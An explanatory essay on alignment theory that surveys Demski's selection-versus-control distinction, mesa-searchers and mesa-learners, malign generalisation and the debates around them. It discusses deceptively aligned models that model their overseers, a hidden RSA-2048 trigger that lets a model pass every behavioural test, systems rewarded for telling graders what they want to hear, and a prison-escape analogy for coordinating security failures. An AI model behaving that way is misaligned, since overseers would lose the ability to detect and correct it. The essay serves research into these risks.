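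### How selection and control nest

According to Demski, the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. The system has a model of its surroundings and searches it for a good plan. We can measure its success as a selector, by how well the chosen plan scores in the model, or as a controller, by what happens in the world. Suppose a delivery robot compares 1,000 routes on its stored map and picks the shortest. The search has achieved about 10 bits of optimisation, even if a bridge on that route closed last week and the robot never arrives. Demski thinks that people who conflate selection and control in a system like this are mistaking the model for the thing it models.

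Searches also produce controllers. Evolution produced plants by testing genes in the real world, and engineers can train a network to steer a robot by running it many times in a physics simulation.

A search may in turn need a controller to guide it. If each test of a new alloy takes a month, the time spent on a bad test can't be recovered, so choosing what to test next is a control problem, with the target of finding a good alloy quickly. It may then be worth modelling how strength depends on composition, and searching that model for the most informative series of tests. Demski points out that estimation-of-distribution algorithms already model which options look promising. They rarely plan their tests by an inner search, because such planning is worthwhile only when each test takes a lot of time or money.

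### Looking for the critical difference

Because selection and control are so often nested inside each other, a single feature that always separates them would help. Demski tested several candidates against his own examples.

Whether feedback is perfect doesn't distinguish selection from control, though it seems to at first. A selection process can find out how good an option is by evaluating it, whereas a controller learns the full outcome only when it is too late to change it. The difficulty of evaluation also seems to connect the two. A program that can check options instantly can check them all and output the best. The longer each check takes, the fewer it can make and the more cleverly it has to choose them. If it can't check any, it must get its one output right first time, as a controller does. But a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller, and many searches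 have imperfect feedback. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the error from a small sample of the data at each step. A chess program can't calculate the true quality of a move, so it estimates it from positions further down the tree.

One reader objected that Demski had the relation backwards, and that engineers resort to search when they can't work out the right action directly. For example, nobody needs to simulate heating schedules for a hot tub, because no schedule will beat leaving the heater on until the water is warm enough. Demski replied that search is most useful in games like chess, where the rules are completely known and nothing is hidden. Both have a point, since a player can know the rules of chess without knowing which moves win. Search helps when someone has a good model but can't easily derive the best action from it.

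Another way to distinguish selection from control is by whether one choice affects later ones, but Demski gives the bandit task as a counterexample. The criterion fits simulated annealing, where testing one candidate makes no other better or worse, and missile guidance, where turning left changes which turns will work next. In the bandit task, pulling an arm doesn't change any arm's odds. Playing is still a control problem, because each pull earns a real reward or fails to, and the player has to weigh what a pull might teach against the reward it might forgo. The network that sacrificed reward on its first pull to find out which arm gave the most reward made this trade-off.

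The bandit problem suggests defining the distinction by whether intermediate results count. In an offline process only the final result matters, so a training run can go badly for a million steps if it ends well, whereas in an online process every result matters. A company would hesitate to run gradient descent on a network already serving its customers, since performance can drop sharply before it improves. Demski thought this was the best definition he had. It also made him less surprised that black-box optimisation, which uses only the final score of each attempt, had beaten reinforcement learning on some problems. Researchers had originally conceived of reinforcement learning for agents that learn as they act, but they often used it offline to produce a finished agent.

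His counterexample this time was evolution, which he considered obviously a selection process, although it seems more online than offline. Some readers weren't convinced that evolution is selection in his sense. Its feedback is noisy, each generation can only modify the one before, and it never stops to output a result. Anyone willing to count evolution as control can reject the counterexample and keep the online criterion.

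The remaining candidate is that "selection" describes what happens inside a process, namely its options, trials and evaluations, while "control" describes a thing's effect on its surroundings, whatever happens inside it. But people also look at a selection process from outside when they ask how the network that training produced will perform on new data, and they look at a controller from inside when they try to find the parts that correspond to beliefs, goals and plans.

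This led Demski to suggest that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. Some objects mostly suit one kind, but a chess program needs both, because control analysis helps predict how it will do against a human opponent and selection analysis helps explain its tree search. He ended by saying that he was probably still somewhat confused. One of Hubinger's co-authors endorsed the idea of two analyses, and loosely matched selection to the mesa-objective and control to the behavioural objective. In the same exchange, Demski said that "search" might be a better word than "selection" when talking about AI.

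If Demski's suggestion is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a trained network is a selector or a controller. Researchers can still ask whether it runs a search and how reliably it brings about some outcome. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other, since a plant grows reliably without any search, and a planner with a badly wrong map can search and still fail to reach its goal.

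### Later attempts to sharpen the distinction

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines optimisation solely by a system's outward behaviour. An optimising system, in his definition, is a physical system that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. A building site with its builders qualifies, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back and still finish the house in the blueprint. Moving billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they come to rest.

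Flint's simplest case is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on $(x^2-2)^2$, starting from 1. If someone changes the estimate to 3 halfway through, the program still reaches about 1.414. Flint wrongly takes the basin to be every number the computer can store. Starting from −1, the program settles on −1.414, and from 0, where the slope is zero, it stops immediately. The mistake doesn't undermine the definition, since Flint accepts that every basin has an edge, but it shows that edges are easy to miss even in a program of a few lines.

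The weakest part of Yudkowsky's measure is that an observer must imagine how things would have gone without optimisation. Flint's definition removes this need, because the observer can disturb the system and watch what happens. The definition includes trees, which keep growing towards their full size after someone cuts off a branch, but excludes bottle caps, which keep water in but cannot bring spilt water back. Flint calls the range of disturbances that a system can recover from its robustness, which is close to the "control power" that Demski had hoped for.

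However, Flint's definition also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimising system, if a weak one, and he does not say how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be. He also does not expect every optimising system to have a separate part that does the optimising, since a robot moving a vase divides neatly into an engine and an object, but a tree doesn't. The definition leaves out the system's internal algorithm, which is what someone studying a trained network most wants to know about.

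Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, combined Flint's idea with Demski's. He distinguishes internal optimisation, which is search inside a system, from external optimisation, which is what Flint describes. These terms separate mechanism from effect more cleanly than "selection" and "control" do. Shimi also held that every internal optimiser is an external one. A commenter objected that a search through an inaccurate model may achieve nothing outside the computer. Shimi answered that the program's own memory still moves reliably towards an optimum, so the search counts as external optimisation if one draws the system's boundary around the program. This answer preserves the claim only by changing the target of optimisation from the outside world to something inside the computer.

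John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, proposed in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) that the important difference is whether a search operates on objects themselves or on a description of them. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. They can take the rocks to a balance one at a time, discard any that outweigh the reference, and compare each of the others with the best so far. Or they can weigh all the rocks first, type the masses into a spreadsheet and make the same comparisons between numbers. The algorithm is the same, but the first search operates on the rocks and the second on their recorded masses. Wentworth thinks this is usually the difference people have in mind when they contrast selection with control.

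His example also shows when making a map saves work. With 1,000 rocks, the direct method takes between 1,000 and 2,000 weighings for each new reference weight. Sorting the rocks by weight on the balance first takes about 10,000 weighings, but each new reference then takes only about 10, so sorting requires fewer weighings overall after about ten references. Wentworth calls a map a capital investment because people can use it for tasks that nobody had in mind when they made it. Searching the territory involves fewer assumptions. A typing error in a spreadsheet can't spoil it, and many feedback controllers work well even when their designers' model of the system is slightly wrong.

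Wentworth's version explains why the missile was so hard to classify, since on his view untaken options exist only in a model. It also puts evolution on the territory side, because evolution tests living organisms and reaches only a tiny part of the space of possible DNA sequences. But a commenter observed that a spreadsheet is also a physical object, and the same is true of a network's memory. Wentworth closed by asking how to recognise a map embedded in the world, or a search running on that map. Until researchers can answer that, they can't confidently apply his distinction to the inside of a network.

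Richard Ngo came back to the subject in *On Goal-Models* (2026), where he wants to describe an agent's goal as a model of how the world should be, rather than a function that scores every possible world. A rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on course and corrects, without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. Ngo thinks this description suits agents that are already near their goals, such as a chief executive keeping a company growing steadily. A student who hopes to run a large company one day is too far from that goal to reach it by small corrections, and first has to select a plan. This suggests an outer loop of selection around an inner loop of control, but Ngo suspects that another loop of control surrounds both, in which people pick goals that fit their idea of who they are.

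A commenter objected that choosing a career is still control in Demski's sense, because the student gets only one. Selection would be closer to a dancer learning half a dozen dances, performing them all and keeping the one her coach preferred. Demski's account of nesting removes most of this disagreement, because the student selects among plans in a model in order to control the one life that follows. Ngo adds a claim about when each description is useful. But he calls the idea inchoate and says he doesn't know what a world-model is, so nobody can yet use the idea to test whether a given system has a goal-model.

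*Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) uses similar words for a different distinction, which concerns why something is good at producing an outcome. In predictive optimisation, predictions about what will work guide the behaviour, as when a hacker finds a way into a secure system. In selective optimisation, some past process kept whatever worked, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Tree search in Connect Four counts as predictive here, although Demski would call it selection, like evolution. The essay separates tree search from evolution because a predictive optimiser should keep achieving its goal in new conditions as long as its model is accurate, while behaviour produced by selection tends to generalise poorly.

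The essay allows that many real cases are mixtures. One commenter doubted that gradient descent counts as selection, since it has no pool of candidates to accept or reject, and another asked whether prediction is itself an internal selection among hypotheses. A footnote causes a more basic problem by extending "predictive" to anything designed using prediction. A bottle cap would then count as predictive optimisation, because its designer predicted that it would keep the water in. The term therefore leaves open whether the prediction happens inside the system or was made earlier by its designer.

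## Demski's three kinds of trained system: searchers, controllers and learners

In 2019 Demski suggested that a powerful controller might be badly misaligned without running a search, but his examples were missiles and plants rather than trained networks. He returned to the question in August 2020 with an online essay on what he called mesa-search and mesa-control, responding to *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. That post presented DeepMind's meta-learning experiments as a case of learning algorithms emerging on their own.

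Nevan Wichers, a reader of that post, doubted that the experiments showed mesa-optimisation, because the trained policy could be following a very simple heuristic, such as a running count and a stored rule. Demski accepted the point. A network that improves with its weights frozen may be as simple as a thermostat, so its improvement is not evidence of search. But Demski thought that one kind of system without search might still be harmful.

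### What makes each kind worrying

A mesa-searcher is a trained model that pursues an objective by internal search. The usual worry is that it plans with a world model that could include its overseers and its training process, which would make deceptive alignment possible.

Search takes computation, so penalising computation might get rid of searchers. Theorists had made this idea precise by asking whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could still contain a harmful optimiser. Demski knew of a proposed example of such a circuit but classed it as a controller, because he assumed that the smallest circuit would never search and would instead store something like the compressed results of a search. The person who proposed the example objected that the circuit simulated another agent, which presumably did search.

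Whether a limit on circuit size favours a search or a stored table of its answers depends on how long the search takes. Leaving out constant factors, a circuit needs about $T \log_2 T$ components to simulate a program that runs for $T$ steps, while a table of answers to every possible $n$-bit input needs $2^n$ entries. With 20-bit inputs, the table has about a million entries. A search of 10,000 steps takes about 130,000 components, so it is smaller than the table. A search of a million steps takes about 20 million components, so the table is smaller. A limit on size therefore removes only the slow searches, and may replace them with a stored copy of the same behaviour, which Demski called "exactly as concerning".

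In the 2020 essay, a mesa-controller is a trained model that steers effectively towards an outcome without searching. Demski said that controllers "may not be a huge concern" because, unlike searchers, they don't use a world model to plan strategically. The guided missile in *Selection vs Control* is a difficult case for this view, and Demski had pointed out in 2019 that no technique that works by limiting computation would rule out a system like it.

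Mesa-learners made Demski doubt that controllers are safe. A mesa-learner is a trained model that implements a general learning algorithm in its activations while its weights stay fixed. Demski ranked it above a thermostat-like set of heuristics because a reinforcement-learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and produce new, clever behaviour. Suppose an electrician wires a heater backwards, so that switching it on cools the room. A thermostat will switch it on when the room gets cold and leave it on as the room gets colder. A learner that tries both settings will find that switching the heater off warms the room. The same ability makes a learner with the wrong goal harder to stop, because it can learn to get around obstacles that would stop a fixed rule.

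Demski was also concerned because the experiments suggested that a model-free training method had produced a model-based inner learner. He thought this partly supported the worry about searchers that model their overseers. It supports that worry less than he thought, because the two-step task doesn't require planning, and even a real planner would need a model of only two states.

One commenter thought Demski was underestimating thermostats, since most reinforcement-learning algorithms look like a thermostat placed on top of a model. The comparison is fair, because a learner that acts on prediction errors corrects a gap, as a thermostat does. The learner is more capable because it corrects a model or a policy, while the thermostat only switches a heater.

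The three kinds also overlap, because search concerns how a system picks an action while learning concerns how its behaviour changes with experience. A chess program with fixed settings searches during a game but learns nothing from it. The slot-machine networks learn, perhaps without searching. A person who tries out an opening, remembers that it went badly and thinks ahead in the next game does both. So a system can learn without searching, and ruling out search is little help in predicting how well it will adapt.

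### Why training would build a second learner

Demski admitted that the idea of an inner learner sounds a bit absurd, because the designers have already supplied a learning algorithm that estimates values and uses them to improve the agent's actions. It isn't obvious why training would produce a second one inside the network when it could just make the estimates accurate. He suggested two explanations, and readers of the essay added three more. All five give some reason to expect an inner learner, but they differ in whether it would need its own reward.

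Demski's first suggestion was that the external reward may be sparse, which would make the outer algorithm learn slowly. An inner learner could speed up learning with a reward function that gives faster feedback. In a maze with ten forks in a row, where only one of two branches at each fork is right and the only reward is at the exit, there are 1,024 routes. An agent that tries them one by one needs about 512 attempts on average. With an internal signal at each fork that showed whether it had chosen well, it would need at most ten corrections. Suppose that corridors near the exits were brighter in training. A network that rewarded itself for entering brighter corridors would then learn new mazes quickly, but brightness would mislead it in a maze with brightly lit dead ends.

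This explanation implies an internal reward that differs from the external one, because a copy of a sparse reward is just as sparse. But a value estimate could provide much of the same feedback. The network's weights might store the prediction that bright corridors lead to exits. If the estimate rises from 2 to 4 as the agent enters one, then with a discount of 0.9 the prediction error is $0 + 0.9 \times 4 - 2 = 1.6$, so the agent gets useful feedback without receiving a reward. The two designs would respond differently to the lamps. An agent that only predicts exits from brightness should lower its prediction after a few dead ends, if its inner learning can revise it, while an agent rewarded by brightness itself has no reason to stop visiting lamps.

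Sparse reward also makes the inner learner harder to produce. The base optimiser has to discover a useful internal reward, but it can compare networks only by the external reward. So the explanation works best when training covers many related tasks, enough for rare successes to add up. Evolution had enough time for this. It gets feedback from reproduction about once a generation, but it produced brains that get feedback from pain within a fraction of a second. A commenter observed that both of Demski's explanations seem to describe evolution and brains.

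Demski considered his other explanation more likely. The outer algorithm's learning rate may be too low or adjust badly, and an inner algorithm could set a better one. Suppose a learner moves its estimate of an arm's payout by a fixed fraction of each prediction error. On average, it needs about 6,900 pulls to halve the gap between its estimate and the true value if the fraction is 0.0001, but only one pull if the fraction is 0.5. Both learners can use the same reward, so this explanation doesn't imply an internal reward. It fits the finding that Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network learnt faster when the odds kept changing. One reader was sceptical because he or she had seen many schemes for adjusting learning rates and none that were obviously good. The reader wanted to see what the network's scheme was and whether it worked by itself.

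Evan Hubinger's explanation was that the outer algorithm updates the model only after it has acted, so if a task requires the agent to learn before the episode ends, the model has to do that learning itself. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik objected that this isn't true of reinforcement learning in general, because an algorithm can update the weights after every step. He suspected that training a recurrent network this way on a family of bandit tasks would still produce inner learners.

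Hubinger then restated the argument for a single action. Suppose that every efficient algorithm that comes close to the best policy must perform some operation $f$ on the current observation. Gradient descent can't do this for the model, because it learns from that observation only after the model has acted. The model must therefore perform $f$ itself. Mikulik accepted this but didn't see how $f$ could be learning. By "learning" he meant a change that lasts, and anything that lasts until the next step could in principle have come from a weight update instead. Hubinger gave the example of text prediction, where a model has to work out from the prompt what the writer is trying to do. Mikulik agreed that this is learning in the everyday sense, but pointed out that it may not require an inner reinforcement-learning algorithm. The argument therefore shows that a good model must respond to what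 it has just observed, but not that the response involves a reward, let alone one that differs from the designers' own.

Another commenter was puzzled that anyone found inner learners surprising, because narrow algorithms beat general ones at the tasks they are specialised for. The commenter's example was Dactyl, a robot hand that OpenAI trained to turn a cube. Training produced a recurrent network that could adapt to many possible hands from very little experience, probably several orders of magnitude faster than the training algorithm could. The network would be useless for the video game Dota 2, where the general training algorithm still works. *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* (2019) likewise describes earlier research in which outer optimisers that needed a lot of data produced inner ones that needed little. Specialisation can consist entirely of assumptions about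 the task, such as how hands move or that two bandit arms' odds sum to 1. A specialised reward is also possible, but the argument doesn't require one.

Mikulik preferred a more general version of Demski's point about learning rates. He thought gradient updates are a poor way to track what has happened within an episode. A recurrent network can change the counts in its activations in any way. If the network has no memory, only its weights can hold the counts, and gradient descent changes weights by small local steps that may not lead from one set of counts to the next.

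Mikulik also proposed testing this with MAML, a method that trains a network's initial weights so that a few ordinary gradient steps adapt it to a new task. He expected that training a network without memory this way on bandits would arrange its weights so that gradient descent could easily move between different sets of counts. That result would suggest that weights can track an episode well enough after suitable preparation, and that ordinary training doesn't prepare them. In either case, the stored quantities are statistics about the external reward, and tracking them better gives the agent no new reward to pursue.

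The explanation that most directly predicts a separate internal reward is therefore one that Demski thought less likely. A network that uses the displayed score faithfully and learns from it quickly would fit his preferred explanation and the three from readers. So there is much more reason to expect inner learning than to expect inner learning with a different reward. Researchers have shown that an internal reward can improve an agent's performance, but an inner learner doesn't always need one.

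### Whether text predictors are any different

Shortly before Demski's essay, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Demski asked why people treated such improvement as a sign of mesa-optimisation in reinforcement learners but only speculated about mesa-optimisation in GPT-3.

One explanation is that text prediction sounds harmless. People imagine that the learner inside a text predictor notices patterns and continues them, while the learner inside a reinforcement-learning agent pursues goals. Demski called this contrast "completely spurious" and saw no reason why one inner learner should be more or less agent-like than the other. His view is supported by transformers that reproduce a reinforcement-learning algorithm after training only to predict its recorded actions, since they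 show that a predictor can contain a learner that responds to reward. But this doesn't show that the two training methods are equally likely to produce goals. Reinforcement learning favours networks that earn reward, while prediction training favours networks that predict accurately, so a predictor acquires goal-directed learning only if that helps it predict its data. Both kinds of system should get the same test for whether they learn, but their learners may have different goals.

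Memory seemed a more serious difference, because GPT-3 had no recurrence and had to reconstruct whatever it had learnt from the preceding text each time. Demski doubted that this mattered if the results were the same. A commenter agreed, arguing that a recurrent memory is only a compressed function of the history, so a large enough model with access to the whole history can recompute it.

Another commenter tried to construct a game in which memory does matter. A player has to choose a secret number, announce a scrambled version of it and reveal the number later. The scrambling is easy to do but practically impossible to undo. A recurrent network can remember the number, but a model that sees only the transcript has no feasible way to recover it from the scrambled version. The commenter soon conceded that the problem disappears if the model receives random numbers as part of its input, because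 it can compute the secret from these and do so again when needed.

Another suggestion was that a recurrent network controls its own memory, while GPT-3 does not control its history. This is only partly true, because the text GPT-3 generates becomes part of the history it reads next. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues later extended the idea of learning without recurrence in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*. They hypothesised that transformers perform so well because their architecture favours mesa-optimisation, which here means a learned process that runs within one pass through the network.

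### A weather forecaster that starts to look like a learner

Demski took more seriously the possibility that both kinds of system just have a good model of how the future follows from the past, and contain no second learner. He illustrated this with a system that predicts the weather in a world whose rules gradually become more complicated.

At first the weather is usually sunny, and rain always lasts two days. A predictor learns this, and nobody would say it has learnt how to learn. Next, rain can last longer, and each kind of weather tends to continue. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 70% after a rainy day and 10% after a sunny one. A single rainy day then raises the system's forecast from 10% to 70%. This looks like learning from one example, but the system only needs to store those two numbers.

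Then the chance of rain starts to rise with the number of rainy days so far. The system's predictions during wet spells now get better as it sees more rain, even though its weights are fixed. A particular formula shows how hard this is to tell from learning. Suppose that after $n$ days, $r$ of them rainy, the chance of rain tomorrow is

$$P(\text{rain tomorrow}) = \frac{r+1}{n+2}$$

The forecast chance of rain is 1/2 before the system has any weather data, 2/3 after one rainy day and 3/4 after two. A model could store the formula for these forecasts as a fact about a climate in which rain makes more rain likely. But the formula is also Laplace's rule of succession, which follows from Bayes' theorem for a town with a constant but unknown chance of rain, if every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. The system makes the same forecasts and keeps the same count whether we describe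 it as applying a fixed pattern or as learning about the town.

In Demski's last version, the rules change over time. Rain and sun alternate for a while, then each day is independent of the one before, then long wet spells become more likely to end, then a pattern such as rain, rain, sun repeats. A good predictor must now infer from recent days which rules apply, and it begins to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm. Demski still didn't think it had to contain a new agent or a model inside the model. But at some point it may be easier for training to find one general way of adapting than to store every pattern separately, and he thought a system might count as a mesa-optimiser from then on.

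The example applies equally to a reinforcement learner that needs to know the weather. It also shows that we can infer little about an inner learner's reward from the learner's existence. The forecaster could reach the most general stage without a reward, since its only task is to predict.

### Locating a task or learning it

A system that adapts to new data may only be recognising something it has already learnt. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that GPT-3 probably doesn't learn arithmetic from the examples in a prompt. On this view, it probably learnt whatever arithmetic it can do during training, and uses the examples to recognise which of the many tasks it learnt comes next.

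Locating a task that a model has already learned takes far less information than learning a new one. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 tasks and each example rules out half of those still possible. Ten examples are then enough to identify the task, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Now suppose the task is an arbitrary yes-or-no rule about objects with ten yes-or-no features. There are 1,024 possible objects, each with its own answer, and ten examples give only ten of those answers. A system that gets the rest right after so few examples must already have been strongly biased towards some rules over others.

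The two-armed machine with odds of 0.9 and 0.1 is close to pure task location, since there are only two possible tasks. Networks trained on linked arms did poorly on independent ones, which shows what can happen when the right task isn't among those learned in training.

Demski granted that the boundary is very fuzzy. When GPT-3 parodied Harry Potter in the style of other authors, it clearly drew on a great deal of prior knowledge, and it could not have learnt the same skill from scratch in an alien language. Yet it also did well at an unfamiliar task after a minimal demonstration. Demski still leaned towards a real distinction between learning a general-purpose learning algorithm and learning a very good conditional model, which predicts what follows from a given context. He wanted to reserve the term "mesa-learner" for the first. He wasn't sure where GPT-3 belonged, and he had "no idea"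 whether the reinforcement-learning experiments showed true inner learners.

One reader thought the difference was only one of degree, like warm and hot water. The reader asked whether human reasoning would count as general-purpose, given claims that neural networks can overtake people on unfamiliar subjects such as the structure of DNA. If all learning depends on some prior expectations, even a general-purpose system must have them, and it is more useful to ask how far outside its training tasks a system can still improve. Demski's distinction suggests testing this by experiment, but he didn't say how far a system would have to go to count as general-purpose.

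### The claim that Demski withdrew

Demski originally opened the essay by calling the emergence of learning algorithms "significant evidence" that mesa-optimisation is common in existing machine learning, and suggestive evidence that inner alignment problems would be common in the near term. After an exchange with Rohin Shah in the comments, he struck this out and wrote that there was only a small amount of evidence. He admitted that he hadn't read the paper to see exactly what the experimenters did, and said he should have expected something relatively unimpressive, such as bandits.

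He still thought inner alignment problems would be frequent. Before writing the essay, he had thought of them as a "black swan", a rare event that nobody sees coming. He now pictured a spectrum from locating tasks to learning new ones, and expected systems to keep moving towards the learning end as they grew larger. He expected misaligned behaviour to increase along the way, because training constrains a system less tightly when it learns as it goes than when it only locates familiar tasks. He also saw this as partly good news, because problems that appear gradually, in systems that aren't yet very capable, may give researchers time to develop countermeasures.

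It is reasonable to change one's mind because of an argument rather than an experiment, but the new opinion is only as secure as the argument's premises. Demski sensibly forecast that systems would adapt to a wider range of tasks as they grew. To conclude that misalignment would also become more frequent, one needs a reason to think that the inner learner will aim at something its designers didn't want. The ability to learn isn't enough of a reason, since an inner learner can be fast and general and still be guided throughout by the reward its designers chose.

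## Whether the inner mechanism matters, or only how behaviour generalises

Rohin Shah's objection, which led Demski to withdraw his claim, was that the experiments showed only what the basic theory of reinforcement learning predicts. An agent that observes the full state of its environment can choose the best action from its current observation alone. If something is hidden, such as which arm of a slot machine is good, the best action depends on what the agent has seen so far. The theory summarises that history as a belief $b(s)$, the probability that the environment is in state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the belief becomes

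$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a)\sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. In the two-armed bandit the hidden state never changes, so the update reduces to Bayes' rule. A good policy has to track this belief or something functionally equivalent.

Shah compared the bandit player to an agent that plays the video game Pong by looking at where the ball is. Even Pong requires some history, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, yet nobody concludes that a Pong player has learnt to learn. Bandits sound different because AI researchers have long called the methods for solving them learning algorithms. Shah objected to readers changing their opinions because a training method had found a near-optimal policy for a simple task, not to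 the label itself.

Shah also asked what people meant by the "likelihood" of mesa-optimisation. They might mean the chance that a network's weights encode a search algorithm. The experiments gave roughly zero evidence about that, since they examined only the behaviour of a good policy. Or they might mean the chance that a trained policy adapts without gradient descent, but he couldn't imagine an intelligent system that didn't. The original poster replied that a maze-solving network could hardly find exits so quickly without doing something that could be described as search. Shah answered that if "search" is that broad, any generally intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimiser by definition, and no experiment can make this more or less likely.

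His argument is about what a successful policy must do, not how often training will find one. He granted that deep reinforcement learning comes with no guarantee and often needs heavy tuning. The failure of most of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's networks on the picture task is therefore useful evidence about the reliability of training, but not about search.

Demski accepted the point about evidence. He placed the Pong player at one end of his spectrum from locating tasks to learning new ones, and still expected inner alignment problems as systems moved towards the other end. Shah said he didn't see how else one could think about it. They therefore agreed on the trend, but that leaves the degree of danger largely open. In the same discussion, two participants gave estimates that they admitted were made up. One put about 85% on the problems being extremely difficult to fix within roughly 40 years,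 while the other put about 90% on there being no problem or a fix being possible in that time.

### Competent behaviour with no search behind it

Shah thought the important possibility was that a system's capabilities would generalise to new conditions while its objective did not. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett argued for putting this possibility first. His example is a small network that moves around a maze and earns reward by opening chests with keys. Going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward, so the network might learn to follow the wall until it sees a key and then go to it. In a maze with two chests and twenty keys, it may efficiently gather keys it has no use for. The network compares options only in its last step, when it picks the action with the highest output.

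Barnett preferred the term "malign generalisation", which is when a system trained on one objective does something in deployment so bad that its designers would rather it had failed completely. The term applies regardless of what is inside the system. nostalgebraist argued similarly, using Hubinger and colleagues' example of a maze with red doors. A simple classifier trained on those doors could still identify red things perfectly in mazes where the doors are blue. It would keep its competence without having learned the intended objective, as happens in many ordinary machine-learning failures. Hubinger agreed that misaligned mesa-optimisers are one kind of generalisation failure, but considered them the most worrying kind.

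Surplus keys and misidentified doors are not malign in Barnett's sense, since they do no more harm than a total failure would. A commenter asked for a realistic dangerous case without mesa-optimisation, and pointed out that the 11 September attackers must have searched through possible plans. Barnett replied that he had in mind more typical actions, such as walking around or looking for food. He thought the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives before such an action, and relies mostly on heuristics. When the commenter pressed him for an example, he admitted that he hadn't argued the point adequately and fell back on people in general, who are dangerous but, in his view, don't fit the strict definition. He is probably right about everyday actions, but the most dangerous things people do tend to involve deliberate planning.

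Another commenter illustrated this with three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk through an open door but makes no plans. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escaping for one. If the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable, Carol gets out only if all five fail, which has a probability of $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. That calculation assumes the failures are independent, and Bob will look for a way to make them happen together. His chance of escaping is therefore much closer to Alice's than to Carol's, even though he plans for only 4% of the day. On this view, a system doesn't have to be entirely an optimiser for search to make it more dangerous.

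Shah agreed that Bob is dangerous and used him to argue for a broader definition. He distinguished between agents that fail in some arbitrary bad way, agents that are usefully described as pursuing the wrong goal, and agents that contain an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. He wanted researchers to test their proposals against an agent with the wrong goal, whatever its algorithm. Someone who assumes the agent has an explicit utility function might try to find it in the weights and check it, which wouldn't work on Bob.

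A researcher who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* largely agreed. He was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but wanted to keep the claim that an agent's goals can differ from the reward that shaped it. Malign generalisation is defined without reference to goals, and he suspected that a solution would need some view about how agents are structured.

### What testing behaviour can miss

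Hubinger gave the example of a model that behaves perfectly until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody is known to have factored it. Developers can't calculate those factors, so they can't include them in training or test data. The model would pass every behavioural test they could construct, but someone who understood its internal algorithm might find the condition.

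A defender of the generalisation view can describe this as another failure under new conditions, and deception as good behaviour that doesn't carry over from supervised to unsupervised situations. These descriptions are correct, but they don't help anyone predict the failures, because that requires knowing why the system behaved well before.

Demski made a related point in reply to nostalgebraist. He said that people should worry about "impactful generalisation failure", but that the concept gives researchers little to work with. The concept of a "system with an internal search" is more specific, but such a system may be harmless. He thought the combination of the two deserved special attention, and that it was fairly likely to occur because the machinery for complex planning helps a system steer the world.

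Some failures also begin during training, before the system meets new conditions. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* points out that trainers may not recognise what aligned behaviour looks like. An aligned system probably wouldn't always tell its graders what they most wanted to hear, so graders who reward a system for doing so are selecting for the wrong behaviour, which then generalises as trained.

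### Demski's wider definition of a controller

In his 2020 essay, Demski contrasted mesa-controllers with mesa-searchers. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), he defined a mesa-controller as any trained system with a strategy that effectively steers towards an objective, including one that searches. Both a thermostat-like rule and a set of memorised interventions that work qualify.

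Richard Ngo asked what wouldn't count as a mesa-controller. He argued that if the term just means a capable system, the field doesn't need a new word, and he suggested "competent policy" instead. Some competent policies search, some learn, some do both and possibly some do neither. This wording would also make clear that searchers are a kind of controller. Ngo began to doubt whether "mesa-optimisation" described an important set of possibilities, because he couldn't see what the realistic alternative was, or whether the term still applied to a policy that receives a weight update every minute.

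Demski responded by excluding systems that are totally myopic. A question-answering system might be highly competent, but if it considers only its present answer, it isn't steering the world toward any outcome, even when the answer is bad. This exclusion makes the term more specific than "competent policy". However, Demski wasn't sure how to define total myopia and thought there might be several reasonable definitions, so it is still unclear which systems his category includes. Ngo thought the revised idea sounded like agency and proposed the term "mesa-agent".

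Demski included searchers because he couldn't see where to draw the line between them and everything else. He set out a six-level scale. To illustrate it, suppose a system receives an even number $b$ between 0 and 2,000 and has to output the whole number $x$ that minimises $x^2 - bx$.

| Level on Demski's scale | How such a system could choose $x$ |
|---|---|
| Brute-force search | Try all 1,001 values from 0 to 1,000 |
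| Heuristic search | Start from a plausible guess and try nearby values |
| Efficient iteration, such as binary search | Check which way the curve slopes and halve the range, about ten times |
| Direct use of knowledge, such as calculus | Set the slope $2x - b$ to zero and output $b/2$ |
| Light computation, such as a decision tree | Ask a few questions about the size of $b$ and output a typical answer |
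| Lookup table | Read the answer from 1,001 stored entries |

Four of these, the brute-force search, the binary search, the calculus formula and the table, give the same answer for every value of $b$ in the table, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs on those values. If $b$ is 3,000, the formula still gives the right answer, 1,500, but the table has no entry. The critics are right that outputs cause the harm, but the mechanism determines what the outputs will be in cases nobody has tried.

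### Whether a misaligned goal needs a search

*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that a searcher and a non-searching controller are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the consequences are the same. Demski adds that if controllers without search do turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier case to guard against but still part of the problem. The argument is true almost by definition if "equally effective" means doing equally well in every situation. But in practice developers can only observe that two systems do equally well in training, and such systems may not be equally dangerous.

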